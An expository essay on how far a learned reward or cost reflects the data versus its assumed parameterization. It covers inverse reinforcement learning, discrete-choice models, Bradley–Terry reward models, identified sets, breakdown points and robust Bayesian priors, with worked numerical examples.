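# How Much of a Learned Reward or Cost Comes from the Data and How Much from Its Parameterization

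## How data and assumptions combine in a learned reward

A learned reward is a function, fitted to human choices, that scores outcomes or actions by how much people appear to value them. A learned cost is the same kind of function with the sign reversed. Economists fit these functions to predict how people would respond to a tax or price that nobody has tried. Engineers fit them to give a machine an objective that is hard to write down, such as driving well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Its examples include a model of Danish car ownership that predicts the effect of lower car taxes, and a model of route choice in Google Maps with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips.

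Datasets record people's choices, such as the roads they took or the answers they picked, but never the reward itself. As the essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, every method must therefore assume some relation between the reward and the data. The fitted function combines the data with these assumptions, and a reader cannot tell from the function alone which parts came from the data and which from the assumptions.

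### Rewards from demonstrations

The usual setting is a sequential decision problem called a Markov decision process. In an example that John Rust made standard in economics in 1987, the manager of a bus fleet decides each month whether to keep an engine or replace it. The state s is the engine's mileage, and the action a is "keep" or "replace". The transition probability p(s' | s, a) is the chance that the mileage will be s' next month. The reward r(s, a) is minus the running cost for "keep" and minus the price of a new engine for "replace". A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count today. With β = 0.9, a reward of 10 two months away counts as 8.1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

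An action's full value includes what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s' | s, a) V(s')

Here the sum runs over possible next states, and V(s') is the value of being in state s' and choosing well from then on.

A perfect maximizer would always take the action with the highest Q. Real managers facing the same mileage make different choices, and a model that gives some of those choices zero probability cannot fit the data. Economists get round this by adding to each action's reward a random term, the choice error, which the manager knows and the analyst does not. If the errors are independent draws from a particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, with scale σ, then the policy has the softmax form:

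π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), summing over all actions b

The probability of choosing the better action depends a good deal on the scale σ. When two actions differ in Q by 1, that probability is 88% at σ = 0.5, 73% at σ = 1 and 62% at σ = 2.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behavior by running this calculation backwards. If managers are observed to replace the engine in 80% of cases at some mileage, the softmax formula gives a gap of σ × ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39σ, between the two Q values. The 80% comes from the data, but the 1.39 also depends on the assumed error curve. Turning the gap in Q into a gap in r takes further assumptions about β and about what managers expect to happen next.

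Machine-learning researchers often reach the same formula by assuming that the agent earns a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that when the scales match, this account and the economists' give every sequence of states and actions the same probability. No amount of behavioral data can then favor one over the other, but they are still different claims about people. In the economists' account, the random term is part of what the manager wants. The entropy account implies a taste for mixing one's choices, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for anyone to have that taste.

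### Rewards from pairwise preferences

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one, and developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict the picks. The standard link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice, comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

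This is the softmax with two options, σ = 1 and no future to consider. If 75% of raters prefer A, the implied score gap is ln 3, about 1.10. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. As Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of comparison the data cover.

### Four places where assumptions enter

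The analyst first chooses a parameterization, the family of functions from which the reward will come. *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983) shows how much this choice can matter, using the example of a farmer who has measured crop yield with no fertilizer and at one positive dose, and who wants the most profitable dose. If yield is linear in fertilizer, the best dose is either zero or unlimited, depending on prices, which is absurd. If yield is quadratic, infinitely many curves fit the data. For example, suppose the yield is 10 tons with no fertilizer and 14 tons with one unit (F = 1). The curves 10 + 5F − F² and 10 + 8F − 4F² both fit, but the first peaks at 2.5 units and the second at 1. The measurements support using some fertilizer over none, but they don't determine the best dose. A learned reward has the same weakness wherever people's choices cover only a few of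 the situations in which someone will later use it.

The next assumption is the behavioral model, the rule that connects a person's reward to what they do or say they prefer. Analysts commonly assume that people maximize expected discounted reward and have accurate beliefs about the transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust regard this as a strong assumption. They cite research attributing professional tennis players' poor serve choices to mistaken beliefs about the chance of winning. An analyst who assumed accurate beliefs would have to explain those serves some other way, such as by a preference for one side of the court. For preference data, the corresponding assumption is that raters' labels follow the reward apart from softmax noise.

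Researchers must separately choose a distribution for the choice errors. Softmax formulas require extreme-value errors, and the standard sequential model also requires errors that are independent from month to month. Independence fails if, say, a manager privately distrusts one particular engine, because that distrust will persist into the next month. Theory gives little help in choosing the distribution. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, writes that researchers often pick the distribution of unobserved differences between people on the basis of "folklore, familiarity, and computational grounds".

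Even after these three choices, many rewards usually fit the data equally well. Economists normally select one with a normalization, which fixes a value by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes Rust's engine model as setting the reward of one reference action to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lists several options, including one that makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. If a state has two actions whose rewards differ by 4, and the lower-reward action is the reference, the rewards are 0 and 4 under the first convention and −2 and 2 under the second.

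Machine-learning methods break ties in other ways. Early inverse reinforcement learning looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior beats every alternative by a margin. Rawat and Rust report a proof that this amounts to a prior belief in sparse rewards, in which most of the weights are near zero. With neural networks, a regularizer (a penalty on large or complicated solutions) and the starting weights can break ties without anyone deliberately choosing how. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and what that model already encodes can shape the scores where comparisons are scarce.

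### What the convenient forms buy

Computation is one practical reason analysts use the forms they do. Fitting a reward to sequential behavior typically requires solving the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward. With 1,000 states, one step of a standard solution method takes on the order of a billion arithmetic operations, and the search may try hundreds of candidates.

Extreme-value errors reduce the computation because the average over all possible errors has an exact formula, V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). Normally distributed errors are at least as natural, but their average has no such formula, so the computer must approximate it numerically.

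Estimation takes even less computation when the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, such as mileage and the price of an engine. The discounted value of those rewards is then the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals. An analyst who first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data can solve K + 1 systems of linear equations once, then search over weights without solving the decision problem again. Rawat and Rust note that solving one system is enough if the analyst also takes the reward of one action in each state as known.

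Quadratic costs have a similar appeal in engineering. When the state responds linearly to the control and costs are quadratic, the best control is a fixed multiple of the current state, so the problem has an exact solution. Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse version in 1964. As an example, suppose a driver who is x meters off the center of the lane makes a correction u, at a cost of (x + u)² for the remaining offset plus u² for the effort. The best correction is u = −x/2, so this cost perfectly fits a driver who halves every offset. But the cost (x + u)⁴ + u⁴ has the same best correction and fits just as well. The driver's corrections therefore can't show whether ending up 2 meters off center is four times as bad as 1 meter, as the first cost implies, or sixteen times as bad, as the second implies.

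Both of those costs are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a search that can no longer improve has found the global optimum. This helps in choosing the best action, and in fitting if the fitting problem is also convex in the parameters. Neural networks lack this property. Rawat and Rust describe estimators in which a small change in one set of parameters makes the fitted network jump from one local solution to another.

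A form chosen for convenience can still be a good one. The same survey cites work by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a structural model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Accurate prediction of this kind is evidence for the form in a way that ease of computation is not. Manski (2026) accepts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that simplicity can be a well-defined concern when comparing algorithms, but he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

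### What unlimited data would leave open

The economist Charles Manski sums up empirical inference as "assumptions + data → conclusions". Partial identification is a way of keeping track of the assumptions. The analyst supposes that the data are unlimited and asks which values of a quantity are compatible with both the data and the stated assumptions. These values form the identified set. The quantity is point-identified if the set contains one value, and partially identified if it contains several but still excludes some possibilities. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, note that a set containing every compatible value and some incompatible ones is still valid, but wider than necessary. They call only the tightest set "sharp".

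Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers people approve of. Raters skip 20% of the answers and approve 60% of the rest. Write q for the unknown share of skipped answers that they would have approved. Overall approval is then

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × q = 0.48 + 0.2q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, approval lies between 48% and 68%. The width of that range, 20 points, equals the share of skipped answers.

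Most analysts would report 60%, assuming that skipped answers are like the others, so that q = 0.6. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It may be true, but the ratings can't confirm it because they contain no information about q. Manski considers it rarely credible unless the researcher has randomized what goes missing. Weaker assumptions narrow the range of possible approval rates without reducing it to a single number. If raters tend to skip answers they dislike, q is at most 0.6 and approval lies between 48% and 60%. If q is between 0.4 and 0.8, approval lies between 56% and 64%.

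More ratings would shrink the sampling margin but not the 20-point range, since a larger sample under the same conditions brings more skipped answers along with more rated ones. With 1,000 answers, of which raters judge 800, the 60% figure has a sampling margin of about 3.4 points either way at the usual 95% level. With 100,000 answers, the margin falls to about 0.34 points. Leamer illustrates this with a room of volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers. Filling three more rooms would halve the standard error, but past some point the rulers limit the accuracy and the researcher needs a micrometer. Similarly, the developer might need a different kind of data, such as a small study that pays raters to go back and judge a random selection of the answers they skipped.

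Ragnar Frisch used the idea in 1934, before it had a name, when he derived limits for the slope of a line whose variables both contain measurement error. He showed that the data could not single out any value between those limits. Few economists followed this up, partly because they wanted one answer. Marc Nerlove, reviewing another early attempt in 1965, called the lack of unique estimates its "fundamental defect". Tamer credits the revival to Manski and collaborators, whose work from the late 1980s started with no assumptions about the missing outcomes and then added them one at a time. Manski calls the trade-off the "law of decreasing credibility", meaning that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The law ranks conclusions by credibility but does not measure the differences, so people who accept the arithmetic can disagree about how much credibility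 is lost in going from 48–68% to exactly 60%.

In 1983, Edward Leamer complained that economists fitted perhaps thousands of models and published the one they liked. Leamer's remedy was sensitivity analysis, in which researchers show how far a result moves when they change the specification. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* says this had a "salutary but not a revolutionary" effect on practice, and credits the improvement in empirical work to research designs built around real or natural experiments. Manski replies that researchers using such designs often gain certainty by answering a different question from the one a decision maker asked.

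Tamer describes two complementary approaches. A bottom-up analysis starts from the data alone and adds assumptions, while a top-down analysis starts from a complete model and relaxes the assumptions that researchers find hardest to defend. Users usually receive a learned reward as a complete model, with every assumption already made, so the top-down approach is often easier to start with. Tamer concedes that nobody can relax every assumption at once, and that which ones are worth relaxing depends on the problem.

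## Choosing a target quantity and a measure of dependence on assumptions

People may use a learned reward to rank answers, choose a policy, find out how much of one thing a person would give up for another, or predict behavior under new conditions (a counterfactual). An audit starts by naming the target quantity, which is what the user wants to learn from the reward, because rewards that fit the data equally well often give the same result for it. When they do, the analyst's choice among them doesn't matter.

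The quadratic cost (x + u)² + u² and the fourth-power cost (x + u)⁴ + u⁴ are equally good fits to the driver who halves every offset from the center of the lane. Either cost works if the target is how to steer the same car on the same road, but the choice between them matters if the target is a trade-off rate, such as how much worse it is to be 2 meters off center than 1 meter. The two costs also give different answers to counterfactuals. If heavier steering doubles the effort term, the best correction is a third of the offset under the quadratic cost, now (x + u)² + 2u², and 44% of the offset under the fourth-power cost, now (x + u)⁴ + 2u⁴.

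Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a formal test. Write f(R) for the data that a reward R would produce if observation were unlimited, and g(R) for the target quantity. The data are sufficient for the target if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the example, f gives the driver's corrections under normal steering. The condition holds when g gives those same corrections and fails when g gives the corrections under heavier steering. Skalse and colleagues also prove that ambiguity carries over to anything computed from an ambiguous object. If knowing every Q value would not determine the target, observing choices won't either, because the choices follow from the Q values.

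The target also determines which assumptions need auditing. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, study how having been a child soldier in northern Uganda affects a person's wages. One common assumption is that soldiering was as good as randomly assigned. Another, rank invariance, is that each person would hold the same rank in the wage distribution whether or not they had been a soldier. The average effect on wages does not depend on rank invariance, but the share of people whose wages rose depends on both assumptions. For counterfactuals, Christensen and Connault (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* that analysts use the assumed distribution of choice errors twice, first to fit the model and then to predict what people would do under a new policy.

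### The width of the identified set

A user who needs a number, such as an approval rate to put into a later calculation, is best served by the identified set itself. Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, describes how analysts who work from the bottom up report the effect of each assumption they add. For the developer whose raters skipped 20% of the answers and approved 60% of the rest, with q as the share of skipped answers they would have approved, the steps look like this:

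| Assumption about the skipped answers | Approval rate | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48–68% | 20 points |
| Raters tend to skip answers they dislike (q at most 0.6) | 48–60% | 12 points |
| q between 0.4 and 0.8 | 56–64% | 8 points |
| Both of these restrictions | 56–60% | 4 points |
| Skipped answers are like rated ones (q = 0.6) | 60% | 0 |

*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) measures the strength of an assumption by the fraction by which it narrows the identified set. Assuming that q is at most 0.6 reduces the width from 20 to 12, or by 40%. The measure requires the set to have finite width both with and without the assumption, and it does not reflect whether the assumption is true.

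Comparing the width of the identified set with that of the ordinary confidence interval helps a developer decide whether to buy more data of the same kind. With 1,000 answers, the confidence interval is only about a third as wide as the identified set, so more such data can remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

Kline and Santos (2013) made this comparison for American wages in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*. The US Census lacked usable weekly earnings for about a quarter of the men in their sample. With no restriction on the missing earnings, the gain in median pay from an extra year of schooling could range from 1.5% to 16.3% in the linear models that fit the 1990 data. Kline and Santos then allowed only a small departure from the assumption that earnings were missing at random, equivalent to letting 5% of the missing earnings follow any pattern. This narrowed the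 interval to 10.2–11.8%, and sampling error made up a larger part of the remaining uncertainty.

In the same exercise, no straight line relating schooling to log pay stayed within the confidence limits under the small departure, so the linear model was rejected. An analyst who assumed that the true relationship was linear would have narrowed the range by relying on a false assumption. Kline and Santos used the line only as an approximation to the true curve.

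### Breakdown points

The target is often a yes-or-no claim. The breakdown point is the smallest departure from an assumption that makes the claim false. Overall approval is 0.48 + 0.2q, where q is the share of skipped answers that would have been approved. Approval equals 50% when q is 10%, so the claim "a majority approves" fails if q is any lower. The developer had assumed that q was 60%, so it can fall by 50 percentage points before the claim fails. The stronger claim "at least 58% approve" requires q to be at least 50%, so it allows a fall of only 10 points.

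A breakdown point needs a stated unit, because the same 50-point fall can also be expressed as a share of the skipped answers. If some skipped answers resemble the rated ones and raters would have rejected all the others, the rejected group would have to make up 83% of the skipped answers before the majority disappeared. Sampling error also changes the breakdown point. If true approval among rated answers is 56.6%, the low end of the confidence interval with 800 ratings, q must exceed about 24% instead of 10% to preserve the majority.

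Kline and Santos allowed for sampling error when they applied the idea to changes in the return to schooling. The increase between 1980 and 1990 remained detectable until they allowed about 17.5% of the missing earnings to follow any pattern, although it was less robust among low earners. The apparent change between 1990 and 2000 was indistinguishable from no change once they allowed 5% to do so. Estimates that assume earnings are missing at random don't reveal this difference in robustness.

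Whether 17.5% is a lot depends on why people's earnings are missing, which a breakdown point doesn't measure. Kline and Santos investigated this using a 1973 survey that researchers had matched to tax records. People with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to lack valid survey answers, so the missing-at-random assumption was wrong in that survey, by different amounts in different demographic groups.

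When a claim rests on two doubtful assumptions, Masten and Poirier replace the breakdown point with a curve, the breakdown frontier. Suppose raters also click "approve" by mistake on a share e of the answers they rate. Overall approval is then 0.8 × (0.60 − e) + 0.2q, and a majority approves only if

q > 0.1 + 4e

With no mistakes, q must exceed 10%. The threshold rises to 30% with mistakes on 5% of the rated answers, and to 50% with mistakes on 10%. Each extra percentage point of mistaken approvals raises the required q by four points, because there are four times as many rated answers as skipped ones. Testing each assumption separately would miss this, since a claim can hold under either failure alone but not under a milder combination of the two. In the child-soldier data, Masten and Poirier found that sufficiently weak claims still held when both assumptions failed at once. Some stronger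 claims were fairly robust to failures of rank invariance but not necessarily to failures of random assignment.

### Local sensitivity and crossed experiments

Large structural models may use dozens of statistics to estimate their parameters, and analysts want to know which statistics matter most. The economists Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed a measure of this kind. For small changes,

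change in estimates ≈ Λ × change in statistics, where Λ = −(G′WG)⁻¹G′W

G measures how the mismatch between observed and predicted statistics changes with each parameter, and W is the weight the estimator gives to each statistic. Readers can multiply Λ by whatever error they suspect in the statistics to see roughly how far the estimates would move.

With a single pair of answers and the Bradley–Terry model, Λ is 1/(P(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer answer A. At P = 0.75, Λ is 5.33 and the score gap is 1.10. If stray clicks have raised or lowered P by 0.01, the gap is off by about 5.33 × 0.01, or 0.05. This linear approximation gets worse for larger errors. If the true share were 0.95, it would put the gap at 2.17, but the exact formula gives 2.94.

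Λ also takes the logistic curve as given, so it cannot show what would happen under a different link function. Christensen and Connault emphasize this difference from their own method, which varies the assumed error distribution and finds the smallest and largest resulting counterfactuals. They warn that local measures can mislead when the assumed distribution is wrong by more than a tiny amount. Local sensitivity is therefore much more useful for finding which recorded statistics to recheck than for deciding whether a convenient form is safe to assume.

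For a large neural network, nobody can compute the identified set, and there may be no natural way to relax the form slightly. A developer can instead run a crossed experiment, which trains every model form on every dataset and compares the results. Suppose a developer trains two base models (the pretrained models from which reward models start) on each of two preference datasets, producing four reward models. The target is how often each reward model scores the longer of two answers higher.

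| | Base model 1 | Base model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 50% | 60% |
| Dataset B | 54% | 68% |

Switching base models changes the result by 12 points on average, and switching datasets changes it by 6. In an analysis of variance, the base model accounts for 78% of the variation, the dataset for 20%, and their interaction (the effect of the particular combination) for 2%.

These shares describe the alternatives in the experiment, not the evidence behind any one model. If both results for dataset B were 12 points higher, the effect of the base model would still be 12 points, but its share would fall from 78% to 31%. A functional form common to all four models, such as the Bradley–Terry link, gets no share, even if the results depend heavily on it. A crossed experiment is a good way to compare design choices that a developer is considering, as long as the report gives the effects in points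 alongside the shares.

### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values, and updates it with data to get a posterior. In most problems, the prior has little effect on the posterior once there is enough data. Under partial identification, however, part of the prior never changes. Suppose someone assigns a prior probability of 90% to the driver's quadratic cost and 10% to the fourth-power cost. Both costs predict exactly the same corrections, so the probabilities are still 90% and 10% after a million corrections.

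Giacomini and Kitagawa accordingly divide the prior into a part that the data can revise and a part that they cannot. The first part covers quantities that the data determine, such as the approval rate among rated answers. The second covers everything else given those quantities, which here is the value of q once the rated approval rate is known. They credit Dale Poirier with showing in 1998 that, because the data never revise this second part, results remain sensitive to the prior however large the sample becomes.

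A posterior may be narrow only because the prior was narrow. Suppose two analysts have unlimited ratings. One believes that q is about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and gets a 95% interval for overall approval of 58–62%. The other believes that q is about 0.3, with the same standard deviation, and gets 52–56%. Each interval is only 4 points wide and lies well inside the identified set of 48–68%, but the two don't overlap, and more ratings of the same kind won't change that. Moon and Schorfheide, in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show more generally that Bayesian intervals can end up inside the identified set in large samples, whereas ordinary confidence sets extend beyond its edges. The problem also arises in the economics counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, where *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*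 (2022) addresses it by making probability statements about the identified set as a whole instead of a single value within it.

A flat prior doesn't solve the problem. With 800 ratings and a prior that treats every q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior probability that a majority approves is about 90%, almost entirely because 90% of the values between 0 and 1 lie above 0.1.

Giacomini and Kitagawa's remedy is to keep one prior for the revisable part, allow every possible prior for the rest, and report the range of posterior results. In this example, the probability that a majority approves ranges from about 7% to nearly 100%, depending on the prior for q. The posterior mean of the approval rate ranges from 48% to 68%, which matches the identified set.

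They tried this on a standard model of how economic output responds to monetary policy. In one version, the only identifying assumptions were about the direction in which certain variables move. For the response after three months, those assumptions narrowed the range of posterior means by 14%, while a conventional uniform prior made the 90% interval 34% narrower than the one that holds under every prior. The choice of prior therefore narrowed the results more than the economic assumptions that the analyst would normally defend. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have revealed the same pattern in other applications of such models.

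Allowing every prior means including some that nobody holds, so an analyst with good reasons for a particular prior may find the result too cautious. Giacomini and Kitagawa do not claim that everyone should use many priors. In *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) describe a compromise that considers only priors within a stated distance of a benchmark. They recommend reporting robust results next to the standard ones so that readers can see how much the prior matters.

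### Why there is no single percentage from the data

How much of a conclusion is credited to the data and how much to assumptions depends on which is counted first. Before anyone rates an answer, approval could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The ratings narrow this range to 20 points, and the assumption that skipped answers are like rated ones removes the rest. Counted in this order, the data account for 80 of the 100 points and the assumption for 20.

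Now suppose the analyst adds the assumption before looking at the ratings. Without any ratings, assuming that skipped answers resemble rated ones doesn't narrow the range, which stays at 0–100%. The ratings then narrow it to exactly 60%, so the data get credit for all 100 points, even though the evidence, the assumption and the conclusion are the same as before.

The credit each assumption gets also depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. The assumption that raters tend to skip answers they dislike removes 8 points from the 20-point set if it is added first, but only 4 if the analyst has already restricted q to between 0.4 and 0.8, because the two assumptions rule out some of the same values.

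The differences can be large. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's monetary model, one restriction sets a coefficient to zero. Adding it right after the assumptions about direction raises the reduction in width for the three-month response from 14% to 67%, a contribution of 53 percentage points. Adding it after the model also assumes that output does not respond immediately to monetary policy raises the reduction from 89% to 98%, a contribution of 9 points.

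An analyst can average over all the orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does. This would credit the data with 90 points in the approval example. But the averaging rule is a convention, and nothing in the ratings supports choosing it over another rule. It is more informative to report the identified set with and without each assumption, and to state which other assumptions were in force.

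## Working out which rewards fit the data equally well

After naming a target quantity, an analyst next finds the other rewards that would have produced the same data. Researchers have worked out exactly which rewards these are for the most common kinds of data.

### Sorting rewards into classes

A taxi driver waits for passengers at either a station or an airport, and each hour chooses whether to stay or switch. Many rewards would lead to the same pattern of choices, and Skalse and colleagues put all of these into one class. For any data source, two rewards belong to the same class if they would produce the same data, however much the analyst collected.

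An application also groups rewards into classes, putting together those that imply the same answer for the target quantity. The sufficiency test described earlier requires every data class to lie inside a single application class. The taxi driver's choices are sufficient for predicting next week's behavior on the same roads, but not for determining whether the driver would rather start a shift at the station or the airport, because rewards in the same data class can imply opposite answers to that question.

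The classes also let us compare data sources. If every class of one source lies inside a class of another, the first source is at least as informative for any purpose. If neither source's classes all lie inside the other's, data from each source can distinguish some rewards that data from the other cannot.

### Changes to a reward that the data may not reveal

Skalse and colleagues describe a class by listing the changes that turn one of its members into another. Potential shaping works like a refundable deposit. The analyst picks any number Φ(s) for each state and replaces the reward with

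r(s, a, s') + βΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s' is the next state. Suppose that β = 0.9 and that Φ is 0 at the station and −10 at the airport. The driver now pays 9 on switching to the airport, receives 1 for each hour of staying there, and gets 10 on leaving. Someone who leaves an hour after paying gets back 10, which was worth 9 at the time of payment, so the deposit costs nothing. Staying longer doesn't change this, because the payments of 1 exactly make up for the later refund. Over any route, the deposits change the driver's total by an amount that depends only on the starting place, which no later choice can affect. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

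Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 8 and 0, so an analyst can't tell from the choices which pair is right. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens. Redistribution is possible only if the analyst lets the reward depend on the next state.

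Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This doesn't change how a perfect maximizer behaves, but it does change how a softmax driver behaves if the noise scale σ stays the same, because wider gaps in Q make the better action more likely.

The table below gives Skalse and colleagues' main results for unlimited data. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is any finite piece of one.

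| Data | Does potential shaping go undetected? | Does redistribution? | Does positive scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behavior in every state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax behavior in every state, σ known | Yes | Yes | No |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories | Only if Φ is equal in all starting states | Only for transitions that nobody can reach | No |
| Softmax comparisons of any fragments | No | Only for impossible transitions | No |
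| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | No | Only for impossible transitions | Yes |

Optimal behavior reveals little about how strongly people prefer one option to another. A driver who never leaves the station may like it slightly or much better than the airport, and the analyst can't detect any change in the reward that keeps the same actions optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behavior unless the analyst assumes that the driver would sometimes take each of several equally good actions.

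Comparisons of fragments leave the least ambiguity about the reward, because they include comparisons between a single step and nothing. If a rater prefers one hour at the station to nothing 73% of the time, the reward for that hour is 1. Real datasets seldom include such comparisons. When raters only compare answers to the same question, a developer can add a different constant to the scores for each question without changing any predicted preference.

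A rater who makes softmax errors reveals more than a perfect rater, because the error rate shows how much better one option is, not only which one is better. That extra information matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a perfect rater ranks three outcomes, and the ranking fits rewards of either 0, 2 and 3 or 0, 2 and 9. With the first set, a certain 2 beats an even gamble between the other two outcomes, which is worth 1.5 on average. With the second set, the gamble is worth 4.5 and beats the certain 2. But Skalse and colleagues warn that the information about size depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, so an audit should attribute it partly to the assumed link function.

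Much of this ambiguity is harmless when the only aim is finding the best policy in the same environment, because potential shaping, redistribution and scaling all leave that policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitating a demonstrator also doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's true preferences, though understanding the demonstrator does.

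### Softmax behavior leaves one free number per state

For softmax behavior, a short calculation gives the whole class. With σ = 1, exp(V(s)) is the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, so the softmax formula becomes π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and taking logarithms gives

ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Substituting the definition of Q(s, a), and writing E[V(s')] for the expected value of the next state, gives

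r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')]

With enough data, an analyst knows the policy π and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V can be any function of the state. Any choice of V defines a reward through the formula, and Q(s, a) then equals ln π(a | s) + V(s). Since the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over actions is exp(V(s)), as the definition of V requires. When β is below 1, only one function can meet this requirement in every state for a given reward, so the chosen V is the value function for this reward, and the resulting policy is π.

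Choosing a different V is the same as potential shaping with Φ equal to minus the change in V. So if the reward depends only on the state and action, potential shaping is the only source of ambiguity here.

We can measure the ambiguity by counting. Suppose the bus manager's engine can be in 1,000 mileage states, with two actions in each, so the reward consists of 2,000 numbers. The data provide 1,000 independent probabilities, because the probability of "keep" determines that of "replace". This leaves 1,000 free numbers, one for each state. Only one of them, a constant added to all the rewards, is harmless in every application.

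*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same count for data from a single expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with a fixed end time and continuous states and actions, where rewards that fit equally well can also differ in situations that occur with probability zero.

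The softmax assumption keeps the class this small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. A softmax agent picks the better action 88% of the time, and that probability determines the gap of 2 exactly. If a penalty on the squared probabilities replaces the entropy bonus, the agent always picks the better action, as it would for any gap of 1 or more. An analyst who doesn't know which behavioral model is right is left with a wider set of possible rewards than either model allows alone.

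### Two rewards for the same taxi driver

Suppose the driver stays with probability 0.8 at the station and 0.5 at the airport, β = 0.9, and switching always works. Setting V to 0 in both places gives the plain reward, the logarithm of each choice probability. Setting V to 0 at the station and 10 at the airport adds the deposit scheme described earlier.

| Action | Plain reward | Deposit reward |
|---|---|---|
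| Stay at the station | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Switch from station to airport | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Stay at the airport | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Switch from airport to station | −0.69 | 9.31 |

The plain reward fits by construction. Under the deposit reward, the Q values at the station are −0.22 for staying and −10.61 + 0.9 × 10 = −1.61 for switching, so the driver stays with probability 0.8. At the airport, both Q values are 9.31 (0.31 + 0.9 × 10 for staying and 9.31 + 0.9 × 0 for switching), so the driver stays with probability 0.5.

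The two rewards imply different preferences about where the driver starts. Under the plain reward, the airport and the station are equally good, while under the deposit reward the airport is better by 10. Setting V to −10 at the airport would fit the data just as well and make the station better by 10, so watching the driver for longer will never show which starting place the driver prefers.

Now suppose that road works make switching unreliable. Half of the attempts fail and leave the driver in the same place, while r(s, a) stays the same for each action. Solving the decision problem again gives the following predictions:

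| | Plain reward | Deposit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying at the station | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Probability of staying at the airport | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Long-run share of hours at the airport | 29% | 10% |

Under the deposit reward, every attempt to leave the station subtracts 10.61 from the driver's reward and every attempt to leave the airport adds 9.31, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The driver therefore makes fewer attempts at the station and more at the airport. A city planner who relied on the wrong reward could misjudge airport waiting times by a factor of almost three.

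The difference in predictions also depends on whether deposits and refunds are tied to the attempted move, r(s, a), or to its result, r(s, a, s'). If the driver pays only on reaching the airport and gets the refund only on leaving it, the deposits cancel again and the predictions return to 0.80 and 0.50. The original data contain no failed switches, so we can't tell from them which version is right.

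Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities change, an analyst can choose a reward that fits the original data and gives any desired average reward in the new environment. For example, the plain reward for a successful switch from the station is −1.61. Setting the reward for a failed switch to −8.39 makes the average reward for attempting a switch −5 during the road works. That value is consistent with the original data, which contain no failed switches.

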